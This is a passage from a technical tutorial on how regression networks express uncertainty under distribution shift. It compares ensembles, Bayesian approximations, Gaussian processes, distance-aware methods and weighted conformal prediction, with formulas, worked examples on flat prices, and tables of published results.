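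Members of a non-graph ensemble can also disagree little on familiar data. On the ordinary California test set, the deep ensemble's epistemic variance was only a tenth of its aleatoric variance. Under shift it was twelve times as large, whereas the graph ensembles gained little from disagreement even then. The network type may not account for the whole contrast, because one shift removed extreme input values and the other changed how densely neighbourhoods are connected.

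The pairing test, by contrast, can be run on any regression ensemble, and the California averages suggest it would be informative on that dataset. Under shift, the single network's variance was 0.044, which is much closer to the deep ensemble's mean squared error of 0.03 than the ensemble's own variance of 0.417 was. Pairing the ensemble's mean with one member's variance might therefore have given better intervals on average than the full ensemble, although they could still have been overconfident in the districts where the members disagreed most.

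## Bayesian networks and distance from the training data

A deep ensemble's intervals widen only as far as its members' predictions happen to differ, whereas a Bayesian model calculates how much its predictions could vary. The Bayesian model starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, and updates it to a posterior by giving more probability to weights that fit the training examples. Averaging predictions over the posterior gives wider intervals wherever plausible weights lead to different predictions.

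The simplest case is a straight line. Suppose the only input $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 over $n$ training examples, the noise has a known variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior is flat. The intercept and the slope then each have a posterior variance of $\sigma^2/n$. An error in the slope changes the prediction by $x$ times as much, so the predictive variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{x^2}{n}\right)$$

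With $n=100$, the variance is $1.01\sigma^2$ at the average input and $1.26\sigma^2$ at $x=5$, so the predicted standard deviation is only 12% larger there. With 10,000 examples from the same range, the variance at $x=5$ would be about $1.003\sigma^2$, even if no example came near 5.

The growth in uncertainty accounts for doubt about the slope, but not for the possibility that the true relation is curved. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the true relation contains an extra term, $0.1\sigma(x^2-1)$. Within the training data, this term adds only 2% to the residual variance, which is usually too little to detect with 100 examples. At $x=5$ it moves the target by $2.4\sigma$, so the line's 90% interval contains fewer than a third of the targets there.

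*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) gives this kind of error a separate term, misspecification, alongside the error from noisy training targets. Refitting the line with each example left out in turn captures part of the misspecification, because the best line changes with the sample. But the line can also be wrong in the same way for every sample, and estimating that bias would require knowing the true function.

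### From a line to a network

A network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way, so its average over the posterior has no exact formula. Each of the three main approximations has a different drawback.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ and adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)] - \text{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

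The first term rewards fitting the data $\mathcal{D}$, and the second penalises moving away from the prior $p(w)$. The usual version, mean-field, gives every weight its own independent Gaussian, so it discards all correlations between weights. For 1,000 weights it needs 2,000 numbers, whereas a full covariance matrix has 500,500 distinct entries.

The Laplace approximation trains a network in the ordinary way to find the most probable weights, then fits a Gaussian around them. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The covariance $\Sigma$ and the predictive variance are

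$$\Sigma = \Big[\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)g(x_i)^{\top}+P\Big]^{-1}, \qquad \sigma^2+g(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,g(x)$$

where $P$ is a diagonal matrix containing one over each weight's prior variance. For a straight line, $g(x)=(1,x)$, and a flat prior gives the earlier formula. The linearised Laplace approximation is thus Bayesian linear regression with gradients as inputs, and it loses any solution that differs much from the trained network. Its cost also grows with the cube of the number of weights, so larger networks need further shortcuts. The one that Nodet and George use ignores interactions between layers.

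For the same training data, the interval width outside the training range depends on the type of hidden unit. With rectified linear units, $g(x)$ eventually grows in proportion to distance from the data, and so does the epistemic standard deviation. The outputs of tanh units level off, so $g(x)$ and the interval width generally level off too.

Monte Carlo sampling collects many settings of the weights, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability, without assuming a Gaussian shape. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses gradients to move between settings, is the usual reference for accuracy but very slow. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, needed several hours on eight graphics processors to run it even for small networks. Some researchers also treat a deep ensemble as an approximate posterior, with each member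 as one equally probable setting.

### Narrow intervals between clusters

Foong and colleagues compared these approximations on a noisy sine curve with training data in two clusters. HMC and the linearised Laplace approximation gave narrow intervals at the clusters and wider ones in the gap, as they should. Mean-field intervals were about as wide at the clusters as in the gap. All the methods used the same kind of network, so the mean-field approximation caused the failure. Sampling weights from the Laplace Gaussian without linearising the network gave such a poor fit that the error bars filled the whole plot.

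A small example shows why the missing correlations matter. Suppose a network's prediction at a cluster is $w_1+w_2$, and its prediction in the gap is $w_1$ alone. Each weight has a prior variance of 2, and the data determine the sum to within a standard deviation of 0.1:

| | Standard deviation at the cluster | Standard deviation in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Mean-field approximation | 0.14 | 0.10 |

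In the exact posterior, a high $w_1$ goes with a low $w_2$, so both weights can vary while their sum stays nearly fixed and the fit stays good. If the weights are independent, their sum stays nearly fixed only if both are nearly certain, which also removes the uncertainty in the gap.

If a mean-field network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units and fixed input weights, its variance is a convex function of the input, as with dropout. Its intervals therefore cannot be wider inside a gap in the training data than at both edges of the gap. Foong and colleagues still found a convex variance when they made the input weights uncertain too. When they kept the input weights fixed but allowed correlations between the output weights, the intervals in the gap were wider.

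Gap splits of public datasets leave the middle third of one input out of training. The linearised Laplace approximation was the only method that avoided catastrophic results on these splits and also did well on ordinary ones. On the building-energy and ship-turbine data, a network without weight uncertainty had a log-likelihood dozens or hundreds of units worse per test point. A difference of 50 corresponds to errors about ten times the standard deviation the network predicted. On three other datasets (power-plant output, proteins and wine), the same network was competitive with the Bayesian ones, so a gap does not always cause such failures.

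Researchers disagree about whether deeper networks solve the problem. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) argues that the mathematical limit applies only to networks with a single hidden layer, and shows that greater depth increases mean-field uncertainty in a gap. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) shows a three-layer network whose uncertainty widens considerably, though less than HMC's. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) accepts that wide, deeper mean-field networks can represent almost any pattern of uncertainty, but finds that trained ones still underestimate it between clusters. These results are compatible, because a network may be able to represent a wide interval that training never finds. The failures on the energy and turbine data included networks with two hidden layers, while the successes with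 three layers are on synthetic data.

### When accurate Bayesian averaging does worse

A better approximation to the posterior does not guarantee better predictions after a shift. Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to train Bayesian image classifiers and compared them with ordinary networks, which use only the most probable weights. On unaltered test images, the Bayesian version of one large network was over five percentage points more accurate. When the images were heavily pixelated, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the ordinary network.

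The explanation involves inputs that never vary in training, such as the corner pixels in a standard collection of handwritten digits, which are always black, with value zero. The weights on those pixels multiply zero for every training image, so the data carry no information about them. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if the prior treats such a weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior. Noise in the corners at test time then reaches the next layer through weights drawn at random from the prior. Ordinary training avoids this because its regularisation pushes unused weights to zero.

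Averaging over many random weights does not cancel the effect. Suppose a rectified linear unit receives zero before the corruption, and a dead pixel with a standard Gaussian weight then changes from 0 to $c$. The unit now outputs zero for half of the weight draws and a positive number for the rest, so its average output over all draws rises to $0.40c$. The corruption can therefore change both the average prediction and the spread of predictions. In an ordinary network, the pixel's weight is zero, so the unit's output doesn't change.

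Any exact linear dependency between inputs has the same effect. If the Oslo table listed each flat's area in both square metres and square feet, the standardised columns would be identical, and training would determine only the sum of their weights. A typing error in one column would make the prediction depend on the difference between the weights too, which training leaves undetermined. This matches the two-weight example, with $w_1$ as the corrupted column's weight. Because of the same correlation that gives sensible uncertainty in a gap, an error of one unit adds a standard deviation of 1 to the prediction, compared with 0.1 under mean-field.

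The main experiments measured classification accuracy, so they do not show what would happen to regression intervals. HMC lost in some tests but was competitive on digits that were rotated, scaled or shifted, and it beat a single ordinary network, though not an ensemble, when photographs came from a different collection. In regression, the extra variance might improve coverage if it matched the added error.

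Izmailov and colleagues propose two new priors to address the failure. One gives low variance to first-layer weights on directions absent from the training data. The other constrains the sum of the weights, which helps when a corruption raises or lowers all the inputs together. They report that both priors improved robustness, but heavier-tailed priors did not solve the problem.

The first prior suits corrupted inputs because noise in a dead pixel should not affect the prediction. But suppose no flat in the training table had a sea view, and new flats with a sea view sell for much more. A prior that keeps the sea-view weight near zero would give a narrow interval around a price that is too low. The right prior depends on whether the unfamiliar input affects the target, which cannot be determined from the training data.

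### Gaussian processes and how far information carries

A Gaussian process puts the prior directly on functions. Its kernel $k(x,x')$ states how strongly the values at two inputs should agree, most commonly as

$$k(x,x') = s^2\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Let $K$ contain the kernel values between the training inputs, and $k_*$ those between the training inputs and a new input. The variance of the function at the new input is

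$$s^2-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

Far from the data, $k_*$ approaches zero, so the variance returns to $s^2$ and the predicted mean returns to its prior value. With a single noise-free training point, the standard deviation at distance $d$ is $s\sqrt{1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}$, where $\ell$ is the length scale. It reaches 47% of $s$ at $d = \ell/2$, 80% at $d = \ell$ and 99% at $d = 2\ell$.

For the Oslo flats, a natural prior has the mean and standard deviation of all prices, 4.28 and 1.84 million kroner. Any flat far enough from the training data then gets a 90% interval of about 1.3 to 7.3 million. The 500 m² penthouse would get nearly the same interval as a 5 m² flat that was also far from the data. The Gaussian process therefore also loses the trend that larger flats cost more, whereas the distance-based variance of Detlefsen and colleagues leaves the network's mean on its straight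 line.

How quickly this happens depends on $\ell$. The penthouse is 157 m² larger than the largest flat in the table. Given that flat alone, the standard deviation for the penthouse is 68% of $s$ if $\ell$ is 200 m², and almost all of $s$ if $\ell$ is 50 m². Training usually chooses $\ell$ from how smoothly prices vary within the table, which is weak evidence about penthouses. With the kernel $1+xx'$, predictions would never return to the prior, because that kernel gives Bayesian regression with a straight line.

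The computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so it becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 examples. Distance between raw inputs is also a poor measure of how similar two images are, because moving a picture sideways by a few pixels changes many pixel values without changing its content.

### Distance between features

A network can supply a more useful distance. Its hidden layers turn each input $x$ into a list of features $z=f(x)$, and a Gaussian process in the last layer can measure how far a new input's features are from familiar ones. This fails if the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features, a problem called feature collapse. Suppose the only size feature is $x-\max(0,x-150)$. It equals the flat's size up to 150 m² and stays at 150 beyond that, so a 500 m² penthouse gets the same feature as a 150 m² flat. No method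 that uses only the features can then give the penthouse a wider interval. Training does not prevent this, because the features only have to preserve what helps predict the training prices.

Spectral-normalised neural Gaussian processes (SNGP) limit how much each layer can stretch differences between inputs. In a residual layer, which adds a correction $h(x)$ to its input, such a limit also prevents collapse. If $h$ changes by at most $c$ times the change in its input, with $c<1$, then

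$$(1-c)\|x-x'\| \le \|(x+h(x))-(x'+h(x'))\| \le (1+c)\|x-x'\|$$

With $c=0.5$, four such layers preserve at least 6% of any distance. With $c=0.9$, this lower bound falls to 0.01%, so the guarantee is strong only if each layer makes small changes. Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) similarly combines a Gaussian process with features trained to preserve distance.

The constraints can reduce accuracy. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Regression*, trained networks to forecast temperature at one German weather station and tested them on data recorded years later at another. RMSE rose from 0.13 to 0.27 for both SNGP and DUE, while an ensemble's rose from 0.08 to 0.14. SNGP and DUE predicted a wider spread at the new station, but their calibration errors were slightly higher than the ensemble's.

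Bui and Liu's own method uses the density of the features instead of a Gaussian process. They first train a mean-variance network, then freeze its features and fit a density model $p(z)$ to them, and finally retrain the output layer with the density included. Their variance formula simplifies to

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{2\,p(z)\,e^{a(z)}}$$

where $a(z)$ is a linear function of the features. If the density falls by a factor of 100 and $a(z)$ doesn't change, the standard deviation rises by a factor of 10. The density cancels out of the formula for the mean. Prediction needs only one pass, and the same density could be used to refuse unfamiliar inputs.

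Bui and Liu prove that the method is distance-aware in feature space, but this does not rule out feature collapse. The proof also doesn't show whether the intervals grow by the right amount. If the density model is a standard Gaussian with one feature and $a(z)$ is constant, the standard deviation grows with distance $d$ from the centre as $e^{d^2/4}$, regardless of the size of the errors. It is 2.7 times larger at two units from the centre and 55 times larger at four.

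Bui and Liu also trained on red wines and tested on white, and trained on indoor depth images and tested on outdoor driving scenes. Each entry goes from ordinary to shifted data, and the calibration error is a sum of squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies:

| Data | Method | RMSE | Stated spread | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Density-Regression | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.38 → 0.23 |
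| Weather | Ensemble | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.25 |
| Wine quality | Density-Regression | 0.60 → 0.81 | 1.16 → 1.07 | 0.68 → 0.43 |
| Wine quality | Ensemble | 0.60 → 0.80 | 1.15 → 1.09 | 0.68 → 0.44 |
| Depth, outdoors | Density-Regression | 0.036 → 0.360 | 0.038 → 0.136 | 0.08 → 20.7 |
| Depth, outdoors | Ensemble | 0.030 → 0.344 | 0.042 → 0.132 | 0.09 → 22.6 |

Bui and Liu emphasise that their method matches or beats the ensemble on calibration with a fraction of the computation, and the table supports that. But the spread did not grow on the weather data and shrank slightly on the wine data, although the errors increased. The calibration errors there probably fell because the intervals were too wide at first. White wines may have features close to those of red wines, or the retrained output layer may have offset the fall in density. On the outdoor scenes, the spread did grow,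 but less than fourfold, while the error grew tenfold.

### A turbulence model outside its training range

*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) tested Bayesian and distance-based methods on a problem with a known answer. A turbulence closure estimates the effect of small eddies that a flow simulation does not resolve. The closure in this study is a formula with two inputs and three outputs, and it behaves differently depending on the sign of a quantity $D$. The models were trained on noise-free values from one side of $D=0$, then used to predict values on both sides.

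The comparison included an ensemble of 40 networks, MC dropout, variational inference with a full covariance matrix, and an exact Gaussian process. The published average spreads are compatible with the published likelihoods only if they are variances, so the table shows their square roots. Each entry gives the result after training on $D\ge 0$, then after training on $D\le 0$:

| Method | RMSE | Stated spread | Miscalibration area |
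|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.038, 0.041 | 0.015, 0.022 | 0.14, 0.12 |
| MC dropout | 0.043, 0.059 | 0.003, 0.001 | 0.49, 0.44 |
| Variational inference | 0.028, 0.082 | 0.079, 0.165 | 0.11, 0.13 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.018, 0.028 | 0.111, 0.071 | 0.36, 0.29 |

The Gaussian process was the most accurate, but its average spread was several times its RMSE. The ensemble had the best NLL in both cases, although its average spread was less than its RMSE. The scores appear to cover the whole grid, including the side used for training, so the averages can hide large differences between regions. From the error maps, Grogan and colleagues judged both the ensemble and variational inference overconfident outside the $D\ge 0$ training region, even though variational inference had a wide spread on average.

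Dropout was extremely overconfident, but the dropout rate was only 0.1%. According to the formula for the spread between dropout passes, a rate of 10% with the same weights would have made the spread about ten times larger. The overconfidence may therefore be due more to the chosen rate than to dropout in general.

The location of the errors is more useful for judging distance-based methods. After training on $D\le 0$, most methods were least accurate somewhere other than the point furthest from the training data. Grogan and colleagues report that uncertainty simply grew with distance for every method except the ensemble, whose uncertainty matched the errors better. The ensemble was still overconfident just beyond the edge of the training region.

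### Letting the test input change the posterior

Slavutsky and Blei object to fixed distance measures for a similar reason. A classifier trained near its decision boundary can stay accurate far from it, but one trained only on extreme inputs can fail in the middle, where it has never seen the boundary. What matters is how a shift affects the predictions. In an ordinary Bayesian network, new inputs do not change the posterior. Their method, variational inference under distribution shift (VIDS), makes the prior, and therefore the posterior, depend on the test input $x^*$:

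$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:N},x^*) \propto \exp\int\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y\mid x_i,\theta)+\log p(y\mid x^*,\theta)\Big]dy$$

Slavutsky and Blei intend this prior to increase uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. For regression, they use a Gaussian likelihood with variance 1 and integrate over a chosen range of targets. If that range has width $R$ and midpoint $m$, the test input contributes $-\tfrac{R}{2}(f_\theta(x^*)-m)^2$ plus a constant. This term is largest for weights that predict a value near $m$, so it restricts the weights instead of spreading them out. Any extra uncertainty for distant inputs has to come from another part of the method.

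One candidate is a second network that takes a summary of the training features and the features of $x^*$ and outputs a Gaussian over the last layer's weights. To train it without shifted data, Slavutsky and Blei draw many small random samples from the training set, some of which differ from the full set by chance and so imitate a shift. The training objective also penalises differences in performance between samples.

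They prove that, with enough random samples of the training data, at least one will probably resemble the test distribution, provided that every type of test input occurs in the training data. The number of samples needed can be very large. In the bank example, 8% of training flats and 60% of the bank's flats are large. A random sample of 20 training flats would contain at least 12 large ones about once in 200 million draws. The regression experiments used 10 or 30 samples. If some test inputs lie outside the training range, the guarantee applies only to those inside it.

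In a synthetic test, the target was $x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of $x/10$. The training inputs ran from 0 to 0.5 and the test inputs from 0 to 1. VIDS had an RMSE of 0.068, close to the 0.058 due to noise alone, compared with 0.110 for DUE and 0.488 for SNGP. It was also the only method whose spread grew correctly with $x$. The true relation stayed on the same straight line beyond the training range, so the test did not include the bend that makes Bayesian linear regression fail.

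Slavutsky and Blei split each of three public, real-world regression datasets into two clusters and changed the clusters' proportions between training and test. VIDS had the lowest average RMSE on all three. The paper does not report likelihood or coverage for these datasets. The training sets also still contained some examples from the cluster that dominated the test set.

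## Conformal intervals and recalibration

Recalibration and conformal prediction set or correct interval widths after training, using the model's errors on held-out examples called the calibration set. A bank could apply either to any valuation network without retraining it, whereas the earlier methods' intervals depend on how each model is built and trained. But the errors are measured on flats in the calibration set, so the intervals may be too narrow for flats unlike them.

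### Correcting the stated distribution

Variance scaling multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one factor $s$ and leaves the means unchanged. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) derives the factor that minimises the Gaussian NLL on $m$ calibration examples:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

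If the errors are typically twice as large as the stated standard deviations, $s$ is 2 and every interval doubles in width. According to *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, this single factor worked about as well as a much more complex method that adjusts each quantile. But one factor cannot correct intervals that are too wide for small flats and too narrow for large ones. $s$ is also sensitive to outliers. If $s=1$ for 1,000 sales, adding one penthouse with an error of 50 times its stated standard deviation raises $s$ to 1.87 and nearly doubles the width of every interval.

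The more complex method is quantile recalibration, from *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018). For each calibration example, it computes $F_i(y_i)$, the predicted probability of a target no higher than the one that occurred. It then replaces each stated probability $p$ with the observed frequency

$$R(p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\{F_i(y_i)\le p\}$$

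If only 80 of 100 prices fell below the stated 95th percentile, recalibration relabels that value as the 80th percentile and sets a higher 95th. It can change the upper and lower halves of the distribution by different amounts, which would suit prices with a long upper tail, but it applies the same map $R$ to every flat.

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, tested these corrections on 57 tabular datasets, using 15% of each for calibration. Methods applied after training gave the best calibration, while penalising miscalibration during training gave a favourable balance between calibration and sharpness. Without correction, the networks were miscalibrated on many datasets. The paper reports a statistically significant calibration error on 11 datasets, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that most datasets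 had a p-value of zero. All the splits were random, so the study didn't test how calibration holds up when the inputs shift.

Dheur and Ben Taieb explain the success of quantile recalibration by showing that it is a special case of conformal prediction, which comes with a coverage guarantee.

### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered conformal prediction. The split version makes intervals at level $1-\alpha$ as follows:

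1. Train the network on one part of the data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Compute the residual $R_i=|y_i-\mu(x_i)|$ for each of $n$ calibration examples.
3. Find $q$, the $k$-th smallest residual, where $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$.
4. For a new input $x$, report the interval $\mu(x)\pm q$.

With 1,000 calibration sales and a 90% level, $q$ is the 901st smallest residual. If $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no $k$-th smallest residual and the interval is infinite. A finite 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 calibration examples. With exactly 19, its half-width is the largest residual.

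The guarantee requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The new residual is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all the residuals. The interval contains the new target if that rank is at most $k$, so, if there are no ties,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(y\in C(x)\big)=\frac{k}{n+1} \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

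The coverage guarantee holds for any noise distribution and any network, because a poor network has large residuals and therefore gets wide intervals. It fails after a shift because the new residual is no longer equally likely to have each rank among the calibration residuals.

The basic method gives every flat the same interval width. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) starts instead from a quantile network's lower and upper outputs, $q_{\text{lo}}(x)$ and $q_{\text{hi}}(x)$, and replaces the residual with the score

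$$E_i=\max\{q_{\text{lo}}(x_i)-y_i,\; y_i-q_{\text{hi}}(x_i)\}$$

The score is positive if the target is outside the interval and negative if it is inside. If $Q$ is the $k$-th smallest score, the new interval runs from $q_{\text{lo}}(x)-Q$ to $q_{\text{hi}}(x)+Q$. The guarantee is the same, and a negative $Q$ makes the intervals narrower. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that this version typically gave tighter intervals than another method that combines conformal prediction with quantile regression.

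Outside the training range, the interval's width still depends on the quantile network. In the earlier example, the two quantile outputs crossed at 475 m². A correction of $Q=0.1$ million kroner would move the crossing to 495 m², so the interval for the 500 m² penthouse would still be empty.

### A correct mean with the wrong width

A simple distribution shows how a fixed-width interval can fail when only the inputs shift. Let $X$ be uniform between 0 and 4, and let $Y$ given $X$ have the distribution $N(0,X^2)$. Predicting zero gives the correct mean at every input, but the noise has a standard deviation of $X$. On these inputs, the interval ±3.90 contains 90% of the targets overall. Its coverage at individual inputs is much more uneven:

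| Input | Noise standard deviation | Coverage of ±3.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 4 | 67% |

If the test inputs are uniform between 3 and 4, overall coverage falls to 74%, although the mean and the relation between $X$ and $Y$ have not changed. More calibration data from the original range would not help, because ±3.90 is already the right interval for that population.

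Using the ratio $|Y|/X$ as the score would help, because it has the same distribution at every input. Calibrating it gives the interval $\pm1.645X$, which has 90% coverage everywhere. A mean-variance network could supply the denominator if its predicted standard deviation were correct. Conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage, and Min, Peng and Zou (2026) note in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* that no method can generally guarantee the right coverage at every input from finite data without assumptions about the distribution.

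### Weighting the calibration errors

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restored the coverage guarantee under covariate shift by giving the calibration residuals unequal weights. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the calibration inputs, $\tilde p(x)$ the density of the test inputs, and $w(x)=\tilde p(x)/p(x)$ their likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone shows us $n+1$ examples without saying which is the test example. If it is example $i$, the joint density is

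$$\tilde p(x_i)\prod_{j\ne i}p(x_j)\prod_{j}p(y_j\mid x_j) \;=\; w(x_i)\prod_{j}p(x_j)\,p(y_j\mid x_j)$$

Everything after $w(x_i)$ is the same for every $i$. The probability that example $i$ is the test example is therefore $w(x_i)/\sum_j w(x_j)$, instead of $1/(n+1)$. The residual at the new input $x$ is unknown, so the method places its share of the probability at infinity. The half-width $q(x)$ is then the smallest value that satisfies

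$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

With the true likelihood ratios, these intervals have coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ on the test population. But if the new input has more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight, the calibration residuals' combined weight is less than $1-\alpha$, so the interval is infinite. At the 95% level, this happens when the new input's weight is more than a nineteenth of the calibration examples' combined weight.

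In the bank example, each large flat counts as much as about 17 small ones. Weighting would widen the intervals until average coverage on the bank's mix reached 90%.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear regression, then resampled the test set to shift two of the five inputs. Over 5,000 random splits, the ordinary 90% intervals contained 90.2% of the original test targets but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighting with the true likelihood ratios raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, although coverage then varied more from split to split.

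### The cost in calibration data

The extra variation arises because a few heavily weighted examples determine most of the result. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)^2}$$

For the bank, 1,000 calibration flats have an effective sample size of about 214. On the wing data, Tibshirani and colleagues ran ordinary conformal prediction without a shift, using only $\hat n$ calibration examples. Coverage varied almost exactly as much as it did with weighting, so effective sample size worked well as a measure in that case.

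Larger shifts quickly make weighting impractical. Suppose the calibration inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the test mean is $\delta$. Then $w(x)=e^{\delta x-\delta^2/2}$, whose average over the calibration population is 1. Its average square is $e^{-\delta^2}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{2\delta x}]=e^{\delta^2}$, which gives

$$\hat n\approx n\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

| Shift $\delta$ | Effective size of 1,000 examples | New inputs with infinite 95% intervals |
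|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 18 | about 16% |
| 3 | 0.1 | more than half |

A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 unweighted examples, so the effective sample size is already too small at $\delta=2$. That comparison is only a rule of thumb, because whether an interval is finite also depends on the new input's weight. The percentages in the table assume that the calibration weights add up to about 1,000. At $\delta=3$ the total is usually smaller, which makes infinite intervals more common than the table shows.

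An effective size of 0.1 is also impossible for any actual set of weights, because the formula for $\hat n$ never gives less than 1. The approximation fails here because one or two examples may have most of the weight. An approximate effective size of 19 would require about 154,000 calibration examples.

Small shifts in many inputs can reduce the effective sample size as much as a large shift in one. If 20 independent inputs each move by half a standard deviation, 1,000 examples have an effective size of about 7.

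### Coverage from one calibration set

The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the bank might have collected, but the bank has only one. Pournaderi (2026) notes in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that, even without a shift, about half of large calibration sets give intervals with less than the stated coverage. The shortfall is usually small. With 1,000 examples and a 90% level, the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets is about one percentage point. Replacing 1,000 with the effective sample sizes for the Gaussian example raises the standard deviation to about 1.6 points at $\delta=1$ and 7 points at $\delta=2$.

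In *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, Lou and Luo (2026) try to limit how often a calibration set gives too little coverage. Their method repeatedly multiplies the likelihood-ratio weights by random numbers to represent uncertainty about the calibration population. For each draw, it finds the interval width that would keep the miss rate within the target. It then chooses a width that is large enough for 95% of the draws.

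Their synthetic test uses the $N(0,X^2)$ distribution, with test inputs shifted towards the noisy end. Each of 10,000 trials had 200 calibration examples and a target miss rate of 10%. A trial failed if the true miss rate on the shifted population was higher than 10%:

| Method | Weights for the shift | Trials that failed | Average miss rate | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian quadrature | no | 92.3% | 14.4% | 9.35 |
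| Risk-controlling prediction sets | no | 85.2% | 13.3% | 9.67 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | yes | 42.8% | 9.5% | 10.98 |
| Weighted Bayesian conformal | yes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 13.41 |

Weighted conformal prediction met its guarantee of average coverage, but for 42.8% of the calibration sets, its intervals still missed the true value too often. The Bayesian version reduced that share to the intended 5% by making the intervals 22% longer. With unlimited calibration data, the shortest fixed-width interval with 90% coverage would be 10.6 long.

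Lou and Luo also predicted household wealth from satellite images in nine countries that were absent from training. Their method failed in 1.6% of 747 trials, compared with 18.7% for weighted conformal prediction and 29.0% for unweighted Bayesian quadrature. The shift seems to have been fairly harmless, since even the unweighted methods had average miss rates below 10%. Lou and Luo excluded trials with too little overlap between the calibration and test inputs.

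Pournaderi keeps the weighted quantile but runs it at a slightly higher level. If no likelihood ratio exceeds $B$, the probability that the miss rate $P_e$ exceeds $\alpha$ by more than $\gamma$ satisfies

$$P(P_e>\alpha+\gamma) \le e^{-2n\gamma^2/B^2}$$

Taking the quantile at level $1-\alpha+\gamma$ therefore keeps the miss rate within $\alpha$ for most calibration sets. Coverage falls too low only when the calculated threshold is below a fixed quantile of the test population, so the proof needs just one inequality for a sum of independent terms. With $B=4$, a 5% target miss rate and 95% confidence, this bound needs about 9,600 calibration examples to give a finite interval, while a version that uses the variance of the terms needs about 1,100.

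Bounds based on $B$ are too pessimistic when only a small group has large ratios. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training population and about 1% of the test population, with a likelihood ratio of 21. A bound based on the maximum ratio treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller than it is. Pournaderi shows that the main term of the bound can instead use the average ratio over the 5% of test inputs with the largest ratios, which is only 5.2 in this example.

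In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), Pournaderi shows that coverage errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ only if the average squared likelihood ratio is finite. For the shifted Gaussian, that average is $e^{\delta^2}$, which is always finite. But the average is infinite if the test distribution's standard deviation is at least 1.41 times the calibration distribution's. At 1.73 times, under Pournaderi's conditions, halving the coverage error takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

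### Estimating the likelihood ratio

In practice, the bank does not know the likelihood ratio, but can estimate it from the features of the flats it now has to value, without their prices. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from test inputs. If the classifier gives an input $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$ of coming from the test set, the estimated weight is $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$, so a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 9. The relative sizes of the two sets change every weight by the same factor, which cancels out.

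On the wing data, weights from logistic regression and from random forests both gave 91.0% coverage. Logistic regression had an advantage because its form matched the artificial shift exactly. The random forests sometimes gave probabilities of exactly 1, so Tibshirani and colleagues kept the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the weights at 99. Some of the forest-weighted intervals were still much longer than those from logistic regression.

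With estimated weights, the exact guarantee no longer holds, and a poor estimate may go unnoticed. In an image-classification test by Lou and Luo, a badly specified classifier produced weights that were too uniform. The effective sample size stayed near 80% of the calibration set, which seemed adequate, but the failure rate was 28.0% instead of 6.5%.

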